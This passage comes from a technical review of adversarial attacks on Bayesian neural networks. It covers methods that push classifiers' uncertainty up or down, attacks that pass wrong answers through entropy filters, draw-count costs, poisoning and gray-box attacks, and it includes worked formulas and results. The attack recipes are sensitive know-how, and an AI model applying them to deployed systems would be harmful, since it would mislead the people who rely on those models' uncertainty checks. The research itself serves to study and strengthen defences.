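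Researchers hoped that the same filter would catch attacked inputs, and some recent results seem to support this. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) reports that FGSM and PGD fooled a landmine classifier but also made its predictions much more uncertain. *AEGIS* (2026) reports higher entropy under several attacks for a classifier that predicts a distribution over the class probabilities. But *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that three strong attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, lowered both its accuracy and its entropy on most of 16 datasets.

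None of these attacks targeted uncertainty, so any change in entropy is a side effect. According to Ledda and colleagues, as an attack pushes an input towards a wrong class, the draws disagree more until the predicted class flips, then agree again as the wrong class pulls ahead. High entropy is therefore a warning sign only if the attack stops near the decision boundary.

An attacker who knows about the filter can also target it. Ledda and colleagues recount that a 2017 detector based on the variance of dropout predictions caught 96% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A later attack that also lowered the variance evaded the detector 98% of the time, but required a notably large change to the image.

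Feng and colleagues re-examined a 2018 experiment by Smith and Gal, in which the epistemic uncertainty of a dropout network appeared to detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs. Besides the double softmax, they found that the code preparing the test left the normalisation layers in training mode and clipped the noisy comparison images to values between 0 and 1, although their pixel values ran up to 255. The clipping made the noisy images nearly identical and gave them very low epistemic uncertainty, so the model accepted them and the detector looked better than it was. After the faults were corrected, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty worked no better than total entropy.

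### Aiming at the uniform vector

Arce and colleagues list entropy among the quantities that a point attack can move. It does have the form of an expectation, since

$$H(\bar p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \mid x', \mathcal{D}}\left[-\log p(y \mid x', \mathcal{D})\right].$$

But the function inside the brackets contains the PPD, which changes as the attacker changes the input. The attacker can also only estimate the PPD. A point attack needs a function $g$ that the attacker can evaluate for each outcome, so it cannot target the entropy directly.

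The attacker could differentiate the entropy anyway, which gives

$$\nabla H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \log \bar p_k \,\nabla \bar p_k .$$

Predictive entropy puts an average over posterior draws inside a logarithm, so an estimate from a few fresh draws is biased. With one draw per step, the attacker follows the gradient of the aleatoric part alone and ignores disagreement between draws. With $M$ draws, the estimate misses roughly $1/M$ of the epistemic part. Feng and colleagues attack the entropy directly with ten draws per step, which leaves only a small bias.

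Arce and colleagues avoid the logarithm by moving the whole vector of class probabilities towards the uniform vector, with $1/K$ for every class. This point attack minimises

$$\sum_k \left(\bar p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^2 = \sum_k \bar p_k^2 - \tfrac{1}{K} .$$

As in other point attacks, separate batches of draws keep the gradient estimate unbiased.

The uniform vector gives both the smallest distance and the largest entropy, but the two measures can rank other predictions differently. With ten classes, a prediction split evenly between two of them has an entropy of 0.69, while a prediction with 0.7 on one class and the rest spread evenly over the other nine has an entropy of 1.27. Both have a sum of squares of 0.5 and are therefore equally far from the uniform vector, so this attack would treat them as equally good. An attacker who wants to cross a particular entropy threshold should therefore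 check the entropy during the attack.

The quantity $1 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2$ also splits into an aleatoric and an epistemic part, and the epistemic part is the variance of the class probabilities across draws. Ledda and colleagues' *minimum variance attack* lowers only this part, by making the class probabilities more similar across draws. Their *stabilising attack* raises the averaged probability of the class the model already predicts, so it needs no true label. This also makes the draws' predictions more similar, which lowers both the variance and the entropy.

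A distribution attack can also aim at equal probabilities. Its loss, apart from a constant, is $-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k \log \bar p_k$, which penalises any class with a probability near zero. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) uses the same loss on ordinary networks. Arce and colleagues found that this attack raised the entropy of familiar images more than the point attack did, probably because a very confident network's class probabilities barely change with the input, but the logarithms of the small probabilities still do.

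### Digits and letters

Arce and colleagues tested both attacks on a BNN with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, fitted to MNIST by VI. They took the unfamiliar inputs from notMNIST, which contains images of the letters A to J in the same format. Without an attack, the digits mostly had low entropy and the letters had high entropy, so a threshold could separate them.

The attacker tries to close the entropy gap between digits and letters by raising the entropy of digits and lowering that of letters. With an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, the point attack raised the digits' entropy so much that the model became nearly useless for detecting letters. Lowering the letters' entropy was harder, but the same budget almost removed the difference between the two sets. The distribution attack followed the same pattern.

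Raising entropy is plausibly easier than lowering it. A confident prediction has almost no entropy, so the attacker can raise it a lot by moving the input to a decision boundary between two classes. To lower the prediction's entropy on a letter, the attacker has to make nearly all the posterior draws strongly favour the same digit.

Arce and colleagues also simulated the filter on an equal mix of digits and letters, keeping the images with the lowest entropy and measuring accuracy on those. Before the attack, the filter kept mostly digits and accuracy was high, but the attack sharply reduced accuracy at every threshold. The network is very small and its posterior is a low-rank Gaussian, so larger models or better posterior samples might give different results.

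### Attacks that leave the labels alone

An organisation that monitors only accuracy could miss an attack on uncertainty. In a later paper on a unified framework for defences, Arce and colleagues attacked another BNN for MNIST, also fitted by VI, with an $L_2$ budget of 2. PGD reduced the undefended model's accuracy from 96% to 6%. A version of PGD that maximises entropy reduced it only to 89%.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) presents an attack that leaves the model's predicted classes unchanged. It lowers the model's confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones. If a perturbation would change the predicted class, the attack halves its size. The attacker has to know which predictions are correct, usually from the true labels or a second, accurate model.

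They measured the damage by ranking predictions from most to least confident and averaging the error rate over every possible cut-off. The EfficientNetB0 network misclassifies 22.3% of images on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, so a random ranking would score 22.3%. The worst possible ranking, with every wrong prediction above every correct one, would score about 55.8%. The attack changed each pixel by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised the network's score from 6.9% to 55.3%. After the attack, almost all of the most confident fifth of predictions were wrong.

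Monte Carlo dropout gave little protection. Galil and El-Yaniv measured the entropy of another network, MobileNetV2, over 30 dropout passes. Attacking this entropy raised the score from 9.4% to 58.8%, while attacking the confidence of a single pass with dropout switched off raised it to 62.3%, close to the worst possible value of about 64%. The single-pass attack was also stronger when they ranked predictions by the variance across passes. So for this kind of approximate posterior, an attacker may not need any posterior draws.

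Averaging several separately trained networks helped more, but only against very small changes. With a budget of 0.0005, the score was 26.9% for one ResNet50 and 13.4% for an average of ten. With a budget of 0.005, the scores were 55.5% and 51.1%.

Later work has varied the attacker's goal. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) describes four attacks that distort a model's confidence without changing its predicted labels. One raises the confidence of every prediction, one lowers it, one maximizes the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and one sets confidence at random, which makes the manipulation harder to notice. Ledda and colleagues (2024) argue that all such goals depend on two limits, the lowest and highest entropy the attacker can reach within the budget. They call the range between these limits the *uncertainty span*, and a model with a narrow span is hard to manipulate in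 either direction.

The attacker can also be the model's owner. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes an owner who builds artificial uncertainty into the model for certain inputs but keeps the labels correct, so an accuracy audit does not reveal the manipulation. This is not an evasion attack, because it changes the model.

### The two-stage attack

An attacker who wants a wrong answer to pass the filter has to control the label and the entropy together. Feng and colleagues designed PGD+ to do this. It runs 40 steps of PGD to move the prediction away from the model's original label, then another 40 from there to lower the entropy, while keeping the total change within the original budget. It needs no true labels. They found it stronger than both 80 steps aimed at accuracy alone and 80 steps on a weighted sum of the two goals.

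In their framework paper, Arce and colleagues use the name PGD+ differently, for an attack on MNIST images that first causes errors and then raises entropy, with 25 steps for each stage. This attack left the undefended model with 53% accuracy, compared with 6% for 50 steps of ordinary PGD. Raising the entropy pulls the input back towards the decision boundary it has just crossed, so some images probably return to their correct class.

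### Selective accuracy

Feng and colleagues evaluate the filter by its *average selective accuracy*. They reject the inputs with the highest entropy, measure accuracy on the rest, and average this accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Half of the test inputs are clean, and the other half are either attacked or unfamiliar images. The model gets nearly all of that second half wrong.

Random rejection then scores 50%. Feng and colleagues put the worst possible score at 12.5% and the best at 87.5%, on the assumption that accuracy changes along a straight line until half of the inputs have been rejected. The true curve bends, because the number of remaining inputs shrinks too. If the filter rejects a fraction $r$ and removes only bad inputs, accuracy is $0.5/(1-r)$ until it reaches 100%. If it removes only clean inputs, accuracy is $(0.5-r)/(1-r)$ until it reaches zero. Averaging over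 $r$ gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2 \approx 84.7\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2 \approx 15.3\% .$$

The correction matters because several measured scores are almost exactly 15.3%. Filters with these scores almost always reject clean inputs first, but they would still seem slightly useful against the published floor of 12.5%.

The table gives the scores, in percent, for the convolutional networks that Feng and colleagues also used to test accuracy. The filter has to reject attacked images in the first two columns of results and unfamiliar images in the last two. The unfamiliar images are clothing for the MNIST models and digits for the Fashion-MNIST models. In those last two columns, the attacker lowers the entropy of the unfamiliar images only.

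| Data and method | Attacked images, PGD | Attacked images, PGD+ | Unfamiliar images, no attack | Unfamiliar images, PGD on entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 63.2 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 47.2 |
| MNIST, dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| MNIST, mean-field VI | 35.3 | 20.3 | 83.9 | 18.0 |
| MNIST, function-space VI | 38.8 | 17.5 | 84.1 | 15.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 47.7 | 41.3 | 77.6 | 45.1 |
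| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 31.9 | 28.9 | 77.1 | 21.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, mean-field VI | 30.7 | 24.9 | 75.3 | 16.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, function-space VI | 30.9 | 24.2 | 76.8 | 15.2 |

Without an attack, all the MNIST models separate digits from clothing almost perfectly. Under attack, the approximate methods do much worse than random rejection on both tasks. Ordinary PGD, which targets only accuracy, is enough to defeat their filters because it pushes images well past the decision boundary. FGSM is too weak to do this, and its images keep a higher entropy than the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues tested larger networks without HMC, PGD+ lowered the scores to about 20, and the attack on unfamiliar images lowered them to 15.2 or 15.3.

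On MNIST, function-space VI does best without an attack and worst under the strongest attacks. Its good results on ordinary unfamiliar images therefore don't imply good results on deliberately altered ones.

### What HMC preserves

In Feng and colleagues' table, HMC scores 60.2 on MNIST under PGD+, which is better than random rejection and more than twice the score of any other method. This result does not support their statement that all the methods fail at detecting attacked images and come close to the minimum score. HMC's filter still fails on the other tests, scoring 41.3 on Fashion-MNIST under the same attack, and 47.2 and 45.1 on unfamiliar images.

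HMC's lead over the other methods in detecting attacked images is large and appears in every test of the iterative attacks, so it deserves attention despite HMC's failures in predicting labels. All the models misclassified almost every attacked MNIST image, but the networks sampled by HMC disagreed enough to flag many of those images. This would be expected if HMC preserves differences between networks that a variational approximation discards.

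The HMC network may also have differed from the others in more than its method of inference, since the HMC runs used only 10,000 training images. Or the attack may have been weaker against it, because ten draws per step give a noisier gradient when the draws disagree strongly. Feng and colleagues saw no need for more draws, since ten were enough to break the accuracy of every model. Running PGD+ on the HMC network for more steps, with all 100 draws at each step, would test whether the score of 60.2 holds up.

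### The limit set by noise

Regression models can be much harder to attack in this way. In linear regression, the input affects only the epistemic part of the variance, $x^\top \Lambda_n^{-1} x$, which is tiny when the training set is large.

Arce and colleagues' simulated data have two independent standard normal inputs and a noise variance of 1, and 700 of the 1,000 points serve for training. With their standard normal prior on the coefficients, the variance is approximately

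$$1 + \frac{\|x\|^2}{701} .$$

To quadruple the variance from near the origin, the attacker needs $\|x\|^2 \approx 3 \times 701$, a norm of about 46. A typical input in these data has a norm of about 1.4. A budget of 2, which would be large for the other attacks on this model, raises the variance by only about 1%. The required norm grows with the square root of the number of training points.

With ten training points spread evenly in all directions, the same calculation gives a norm of about 6. A random sample of ten is rarely so even, and the variance rises faster in directions that the sample covers poorly. This is why Arce and colleagues' attacks on uncertainty had more effect on their ten-point dataset.

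Strongly correlated inputs can have a similar effect in a large dataset. Arce and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 points whose two inputs have a correlation of about 0.99. The data form a thin strip, so the model learns little about inputs outside it. They report that an attack with a budget of 2 increased the variance of the PPD and also shifted its mean, although the attack was not meant to change the mean. An attack with the same budget had no effect on the variance when the inputs were uncorrelated.

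The direction of this result is right, but the reported effect does not fit the stated settings. With 700 training points, the variance grows by $1/95$ per squared unit of distance across the strip, about seven times faster than with uncorrelated inputs. Quadrupling the variance would still require a distance of about 17. For the input that Arce and colleagues examine, a budget of 2 allows the variance to increase by at most 5%, and under their KL objective this gain could offset a shift in the mean of no more than about 0.4. Moving across the strip shifts the mean by about 2 per unit of distance. The attack should therefore have barely moved this input, so the experiment must differ from its description in some way.

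A poisoning attack does not have the same limit, because it can change $\Lambda_n$ itself. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes one that raises or lowers the posterior uncertainty about a regression slope.

In a non-linear model, the epistemic variance can grow much faster away from the data, but the mean usually moves as well. In their framework paper, Arce and colleagues ran the entropy attack on a variational BNN for wine quality with a budget of 2. Its prediction error rose from 0.75 to 15.6 points, slightly more than under PGD. An organisation that checks its regression model's predictions against real outcomes would therefore notice this attack at once. On MNIST, the same kind of attack had left most labels unchanged.

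Classifiers have no comparable noise floor, because the aleatoric part of their entropy depends on the input. An attacker can move an image to a point where every posterior draw gives a 4 and a 9 roughly equal probability, however much data the model was trained on. A regression model that predicts a separate noise level for each input would be vulnerable in the same way.

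## What the attacks cost, and how many samples they need

An attacker on an ordinary network computes one gradient per step. On a Bayesian model, the attacker has to average over posterior draws at each step, which means obtaining the draws and computing a gradient through each one. Obtaining a draw can take far more computation than using it, but an evasion attacker can reuse the same draws at every step and for every input.

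### Counting the draws

Each step of Algorithm 1, the point attack, uses $N + M$ draws. The $N$ draws used to estimate the distance to the target require only running the model, while the $M$ draws used to estimate the slope also require a gradient.

The best split of draws between estimating the slope and estimating the distance from the mean to the target changes during the attack. In the earlier regression example, the slope is 2, the current mean is 3 and the target is 4. With 100 draws per step and score-function gradients, the estimate is least noisy when about three quarters of the draws go to the slope. Once the mean has reached 3.9, about two thirds should go to the distance, because any error in the slope is multiplied by the small remaining distance.

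In Algorithm 2, the distribution attack, the number of draws per step is random. Level $\ell$ has probability $(1 - 2^{-\tau})\,2^{-\tau\ell}$ and uses $M_0 2^\ell$ draws, so $R$ levels need on average

$$R \sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty} (1 - 2^{-\tau})\, 2^{-\tau\ell}\, M_0 2^{\ell} = R\, M_0\, \frac{1 - 2^{-\tau}}{1 - 2^{-(\tau - 1)}}$$

draws, provided that $\tau > 1$. Arce and colleagues derive this formula. The table shows how it depends on $\tau$, along with the chance that a single level needs at least $1{,}024\,M_0$ draws.

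| $\tau$ | Average draws per level, in units of $M_0$ | Chance of needing at least $1{,}024\,M_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.0 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1.25 | 3.6 | 1 in 5,800 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1.75 | 1.7 | 1 in 185,000 |

An attacker who lowers $\tau$ from 1.5 to 1.25 to keep the variance finite therefore pays only about 65% more on average.

The average number of draws does not account for the extra noise in multilevel estimates. In the two-draw example, where the true gradient is 0.1, a plug-in ratio from 64 draws has a bias of about 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.03. With the same number of draws on average, an attacker could compute 29 multilevel estimates with $M_0 = 1$ and $\tau = 1.5$. Their mean is unbiased but has a standard deviation of about 0.15. Starting from $M_0 = 8$ lowers this to about 0.08, but the attacker would still have to average over more than 1,000 steps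 to reduce the noise to the size of the plug-in bias. In this example, a large plug-in sample is the better choice unless the attack is very long.

### Gradients per input

Feng and colleagues run 40 PGD steps with ten draws each, which takes 400 gradients per input, compared with 40 for an ordinary network. Their two-stage PGD+ attack takes 800. They average 100 draws for a prediction, and using all of them in the attack would take 4,000 gradients for 40 steps. Graphics processors can run several draws in parallel, so running time may increase less than the number of gradients.

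An attack can also use a single network for its early steps. Feng and colleagues first switched off dropout in the network that classified cats and dogs and attacked it that way, using one gradient per step. They then ran 40 steps against the uncertainty, with ten draws per step. This reduced the model's accuracy to 2% and fooled its detector. They designed the first stage to avoid shrinking gradients, but it also delays the averaging over draws, which takes more computation, until the input is already close to a wrong class.

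### Reusing draws

An evasion attack leaves the posterior unchanged, so the attacker can draw posterior samples beforehand and reuse them at every step and for every other input. Only the sampled outcomes $y$ have to be new, and drawing them takes little compute. Arce and colleagues note that the number of posterior samples largely determines the time per step, especially when they come from MCMC. This is true if the attacker reruns the sampler at every step, which an evasion attack doesn't require.

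The HMC settings that Feng and colleagues list show how much computation this saves. With 20 steps per draw and 10,000 training images, producing one draw takes 200,000 single-image gradients, while using it in an attack takes one. The whole run of 200 draws, including burn-in, takes 40 million gradients, whereas attacking all 10,000 MNIST test images with 400 gradients each takes 4 million. An attacker who ran HMC afresh for each of the 400 draws used on an image would need 80 million gradients for that image alone.

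With variational inference the saving is small, because new draws are cheap once the fit is done.

If a researcher reuses the same 100 posterior draws to attack every test image, any peculiarity of those draws affects every result, and testing more images does not average it out.

### Why poisoning needs new draws

A poisoning attacker cannot save computation in this way. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) gives each observation a weight, where 0 deletes it and 2 duplicates it, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The gradient compares the average log-likelihood of each observation under the current posterior with its average under the attacker's target. Each update changes the current posterior, so the attacker has to sample from it again.

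Naveiro and colleagues say this resampling is the main computational burden when the draws come from MCMC. They reduce this burden by starting each chain where the previous one ended, which shortens the burn-in but makes the draws depend on earlier steps.

The linear regression experiments by Naveiro and colleagues use 2,000 draws per gradient and up to 500 updates, or up to a million draws. These draws take little compute because the posterior has a closed form. In another experiment, a regulator uses a survey of 919 homes to decide whether a new home needs protection against radon gas. Deleting seven homes from the survey reversed the decision. The attack found those seven with 600 NUTS draws per gradient and up to 24 updates, or at most 14,400 draws. The researchers then ran four more chains of 5,000 draws each to measure the result accurately, and these 20,000 draws were more than the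 attack had used.

A poisoning attacker can avoid resampling by computing one gradient on the clean data and making all the changes at once. Naveiro and colleagues tried this on 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse, aiming to hide a link between flooding and zinc. The one-step attack failed to reach its target even with 40 deletions, because the first ranking of the observations goes out of date as the posterior changes. Attacks that resampled came close with 20.

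An evasion attacker can recompute the gradient at every new input without resampling the posterior, so the only extra computation PGD requires over FGSM is the additional gradients.

### One network at a time

The small convolutional network that Feng and colleagues sample with HMC has roughly 430,000 or 820,000 parameters, depending on how its convolutions treat the image border, which the published description doesn't specify. At four bytes per parameter, storing 100 draws of the larger version takes about 330 megabytes of memory. Storing 100 draws of the 218 million sampled parameters in Sommer and Rügamer's language-model example would take 87 gigabytes.

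Loading one network at a time, as Vadera and colleagues wanted to do, avoids this problem. To compute the correct, weighted gradient, the attacker keeps two running totals for each input, a number $P$ and a vector $G$ of the same size as the input, both starting at zero:

1. Load the next network $\theta^{(s)}$ and compute the probability $p_s$ that it gives to the true class at the current input.
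2. Compute the gradient $\nabla p_s$ with respect to the input.
3. Add $p_s$ to $P$ and $\nabla p_s$ to $G$, then discard the network.
4. After the last network, divide $G$ by $P$. The result is the gradient of $\log \bar p$.

The attacker then takes a step that lowers $\log \bar p$ and repeats the procedure at the new input. This gives exactly the same result as holding all the networks in memory at once. For an MNIST image, the two totals contain 785 numbers, however many networks there are.

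To keep very small probabilities from rounding to zero, the attacker can again subtract the largest log-probability before exponentiating. That maximum is unknown until the last network has run, so the attacker uses the running maximum $m$ of $\log p_s$. For each network, the attacker adds $e^{\log p_s - m}$ to $P$ and $e^{\log p_s - m} \nabla \log p_s$ to $G$. When a new maximum $m'$ appears, the attacker multiplies both totals by $e^{m - m'}$ before continuing.

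With 100 networks and 40 PGD steps, this method loads a network 4,000 times. If the attacker updates all the images together, they can run each loaded network on every image before loading the next. The method then needs 4,000 loads whether the attacker has one image or 10,000, although it must keep separate totals for each image.

An attack on entropy needs two passes, because its gradient weights each class by $-\log \bar p_k$, and the attacker does not know $\bar p_k$ until every network has run. The first pass averages the class probabilities across the networks. The second holds the class weights fixed and differentiates one weighted sum per network. This requires an extra evaluation of each network but avoids storing a separate gradient for every class.

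### Attack draws and prediction draws

If a system makes new posterior draws for every prediction instead of reusing stored ones, the attacker computes the perturbation on one set of draws and the system predicts with another. In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, Däubener and Fischer (2022) work out when a perturbation still succeeds on the new draws.

Let $m_c(x)$ be the margin by which the averaged score of the true class exceeds that of class $c$ on the prediction draws. Let $\delta$ be the perturbation computed on the attack draws, and let $\alpha_c$ be the angle between $\delta$ and $-\nabla m_c$, the direction in which the margin falls fastest. If the scores are linear in the input and both sets of draws classify the original input correctly, the prediction stays correct exactly when every wrong class $c$ satisfies

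$$\cos\alpha_c \le 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m_c(x)}{\|\nabla m_c(x)\|_2 \,\cos\alpha_c} .$$

With a margin of 0.6 and a gradient of length 0.5, a perturbation aligned with the gradient must have length 1.2 to succeed. At 60 degrees to the gradient it must have length 2.4, and at 90 degrees or more, no length is enough.

A second theorem covers scores whose gradients change at a rate of at most $L$. It adds $\tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|_2$ to the denominator and guarantees that the prediction stays correct for perturbations shorter than the resulting length, though it may also stay correct for longer ones. The added term should be twice as large, because the margin is a difference of two scores and its gradient can change at a rate of up to $2L$.

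The error matters little in practice, since the guarantee is very weak either way. In the experiments that test it, $L$ can be as high as 20. Even for a prediction with the largest possible margin of 1 and zero slope, the guarantee would then cover only perturbations up to a length of 0.32, or 0.22 after the correction. The main attacks on the same dataset have a length of 1.5. The linear condition was more useful. For small perturbations, the share of images that satisfied it closely matched the measured accuracy.

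From this analysis, Däubener and Fischer draw four conclusions:

1. Attacks become stronger with more attack draws.
2. More attack draws cannot completely remove the effect of randomness.
3. The number of prediction draws does not affect robustness.
4. Models are more robust when their gradients vary more between draws and have a shorter average.

A short calculation connects these conclusions. Let $\mu$ be the average over all draws of $-\nabla m_c$, and let $T$ be the variance of a single draw's gradient, summed over all coordinates. The attacker averages $S_A$ draws and takes one step of length $\eta$ along the result. If the noise is spread over many directions, the margin on fresh prediction draws falls on average by about

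$$\frac{\eta\,\|\mu\|_2}{\sqrt{1 + \rho/S_A}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{T}{\|\mu\|_2^2} .$$

The effect grows with $S_A$, as the first conclusion states, and shrinks when $T$ is large or $\mu$ is short, in line with the fourth. It does not depend on the number of prediction draws, which supports the third. Using fewer draws widens the angle but also makes their average gradient longer, and these two changes cancel.

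The formula also qualifies the second conclusion. With unlimited attack draws, a step of length $\eta$ lowers the margin on average by $\eta\|\mu\|_2$, the most that any step of that length can achieve against the model's full average. The angle to any particular set of prediction draws still stays above zero, as Däubener and Fischer point out, but this only shows that the attacker could do better by knowing those draws in advance.

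### What the experiments found

To test these ideas, Däubener and Fischer compared a variational BNN with an *infinite mixture* on Fashion-MNIST. The infinite mixture has the same architecture and also has random weights, but they trained it by maximum likelihood. On CIFAR-10, they used large dropout networks. Each attack took a single step along the gradient averaged over 100 draws, with an $L_2$ budget of 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, without and with the attack.

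| Prediction draws | BNN | BNN, attacked | Mixture | Mixture, attacked | Dropout 0.6 | Dropout 0.6, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0 | 35.8 | 79.2 | 44.7 | 92.7 | 47.2 |
| 5 | 84.8 | 36.2 | 84.3 | 47.1 | 93.5 | 47.0 |
| 10 | 85.0 | 36.3 | 85.0 | 47.2 | 93.6 | 47.0 |
| 100 | 85.2 | 36.5 | 85.7 | 48.0 | 93.7 | 47.0 |

The number of prediction draws hardly changes accuracy under attack. The main exception is the mixture with a single draw, which is also less accurate without an attack. Averaging fewer draws to make predictions more random therefore does not protect the system.

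The mixture appears to support the fourth conclusion. Its gradients vary about three times as much between draws as the BNN's, and it keeps 48.0% accuracy, compared with the BNN's 36.5%. But the two networks had different training objectives, so variability may not be the only cause. The mixture's very confident predictions also weakened the attack. When Däubener and Fischer attacked the averaged logits instead, the attack became stronger on the mixture but not on the BNN. Part of the mixture's higher accuracy therefore comes from poor gradients, the same kind of fault that Feng and colleagues found in earlier tests of BNNs.

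The published averages allow an estimate of $\rho$. The BNN's gradient entries have an average standard deviation of 0.0316 across draws, so $T \approx 784 \times 0.0316^2 \approx 0.78$ over the 784 pixels. Its average gradient has a length of 0.52, so $\rho$ is about 2.9. The same calculation gives about 28 for the mixture. The next table uses these values to estimate what fraction of the greatest possible one-step effect an attacker gets from a given number of draws.

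| Attack draws | BNN | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 18% |
| 10 | 88% | 51% |
| 100 | 99% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

These values are rough because $\rho$ varies between images. They agree with the finding that going from 100 to 1,000 attack draws barely lowered the BNN's accuracy. For a dropout network with a rate of 0.3, five attack draws worked almost as well as 100.

In another test, Däubener and Fischer used CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and a network already trained to resist attacks. They made only its last layer random. Going from one attack draw to five and then ten lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 45.0% and then 43.9%, and raised the average cosine from 0.203 to 0.255 and then 0.268. Fitting the formula to the first two cosines predicts 0.265 for ten draws, close to the measured 0.268, and a ceiling of about 0.28, so ten draws were nearly as good as unlimited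 draws for this model.

### Ten draws or 250

In the two best-known experiments on BNNs, Carbone and colleagues averaged 250 posterior draws for each attack gradient and Feng and colleagues averaged ten, yet the attack with ten did far more damage. Averaging more draws reduces the random error in a gradient but doesn't correct a gradient that is faulty for other reasons.

Iterative attacks can also take new draws at each step, so 40 steps with ten draws each use up to 400 different draws. If the gradient changes slowly along the attack's path, much of the sampling noise averages out across steps. Däubener and Fischer make the same point about their 100-step PGD attacks, which used 100 different networks even with one draw per step. Their attacks still became stronger with more draws per step.

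An attacker can use the formula to choose the number of draws in advance. Getting 90% of the greatest possible one-step effect takes about $4.3\rho$ draws, which is 12 for the BNN above and about 120 for the mixture. To estimate $\rho$, the attacker can compute gradients for several dozen pilot draws at the original input and compare their spread with the length of their average. Noise makes the measured average too long, and subtracting $T$ divided by the number of pilot draws from its squared length corrects for this.

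Ten draws would be far too few if gradients from different draws nearly cancelled, as they do in Carbone and colleagues' theory. If the total variance is 100 times the squared length of the average gradient, $\rho$ is 100 and a single step needs about 430 draws. Ten draws were enough in Feng and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that gradients cancelled less than this in their networks, at least along the path of the attack. Their budgets were also large enough to defeat almost any undefended network, so an inefficient attack could still succeed. Tests with small budgets, or tests of HMC's uncertainty, may need more draws.

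### The size limit of HMC

Full-batch HMC needs more computation as the dataset and the network grow. If Feng and colleagues had used all 60,000 MNIST training images, each draw would have needed 1.2 million single-image gradients instead of 200,000. In larger networks, each gradient takes longer to compute, and each path usually needs more steps. If the computation per independent draw grows as $D^{5/4}$ with the number of parameters $D$, as Hoffman and Gelman report, then going from 820,000 parameters to the 11.2 million of an image classifier in Sommer and Rügamer's survey multiplies it by about 26. That rule assumes a well-behaved posterior, and the many separate peaks in a neural network's posterior can make the actual increase larger.

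The practical limit of a few hundred thousand parameters that Feng and colleagues cite therefore applies to ordinary computing resources, and Izmailov and colleagues exceeded it with their TPU runs. Small-batch samplers need much less computation per step. For example, a sampler that uses batches of 128 images and keeps every hundredth step computes 12,800 single-image gradients per draw, however large the training set is.

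These limits apply only to producing the draws. Once someone has sampled a large network, attacking it with 40 PGD steps and ten draws takes 400 gradients per input, about ten times the computation needed to attack one ordinary network of the same size. A company with enough compute to average ten or more networks for every prediction therefore also has enough to test them with these attacks.

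## Attacks with partial knowledge, and defences

Most of the attackers so far had access to the defender's posterior draws. A real attacker may know only roughly what kind of model the defender uses, and may have some similar data. With this *gray-box* access, the attacker can fit a substitute model, sample from its posterior and run Algorithm 1 or 2 on those draws. The attack works if the altered input also misleads the defender's model.

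### Averaging over candidate models

An attacker who can't tell which model the defender uses can list candidates $\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_K$ and give each a weight $\pi_k$ for how likely it is to be the right one. Arce and colleagues then replace the PPD with a weighted average:

$$p(y \mid x', \mathcal{D}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \int p(y \mid x', \theta_k)\, p(\theta_k \mid \mathcal{M}_k, \mathcal{D})\, d\theta_k .$$

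Sampling from it takes one extra step, picking a model with probability $\pi_k$ before drawing its parameters. If the attacker also sees some of the defender's predictions, they can update the weights $\pi_k$ with Bayes' rule.

This average treats the defender as if it used all the candidates at once, whereas it uses only one. If candidate $k$ predicts $\mu_k$ at the altered input and the weighted mean is $\bar\mu$, the expected squared miss of a point attack is

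$$\sum_k \pi_k (\mu_k - G^*)^2 = (\bar\mu - G^*)^2 + \sum_k \pi_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2 .$$

An attack on the averaged PPD minimises only the first term on the right. Suppose the target is 3 and two equally likely candidates predict 2 and 4. Their average equals the target, but the attack misses by 1 whichever model the defender uses. An attacker who wants to minimise the expected miss should compute the gradient of Algorithm 1 for each candidate and average the results. For the log loss, the attacker should likewise average the probabilities within each candidate, then average the resulting log losses across candidates.

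### The winery with less information

Arce and colleagues repeated the winery attack with four kinds of missing knowledge. Each attacker used a single substitute model, so these experiments do not test the averaging scheme. The attackers again tried to raise the expected value of a bottle to 3, this time ignoring production costs. The table gives the remaining distance from that target at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5.

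| What the attacker knows | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Everything | close to 0 |
| Everything except the network's architecture | close to 0 |
| Only the seven most predictive of the 11 measurements | 0.43 |
| Only a third of the training data | 0.73 |
| Only the seven least predictive measurements | 1.36 |

A wine with a score near 6 has a value of about $\exp(0.36) \approx 1.4$, so the distance before any attack is about 1.6. The attacker with the seven best measurements covers roughly three quarters of that distance, and the attacker with a third of the data covers about half. The attacker with the seven worst measurements covers only about 15%, although Arce and colleagues call this attack "reasonably effective". The two sets of seven must share three measurements, so the difference between 0.43 and 1.36 comes from knowing the four strongest predictors instead of the four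 weakest.

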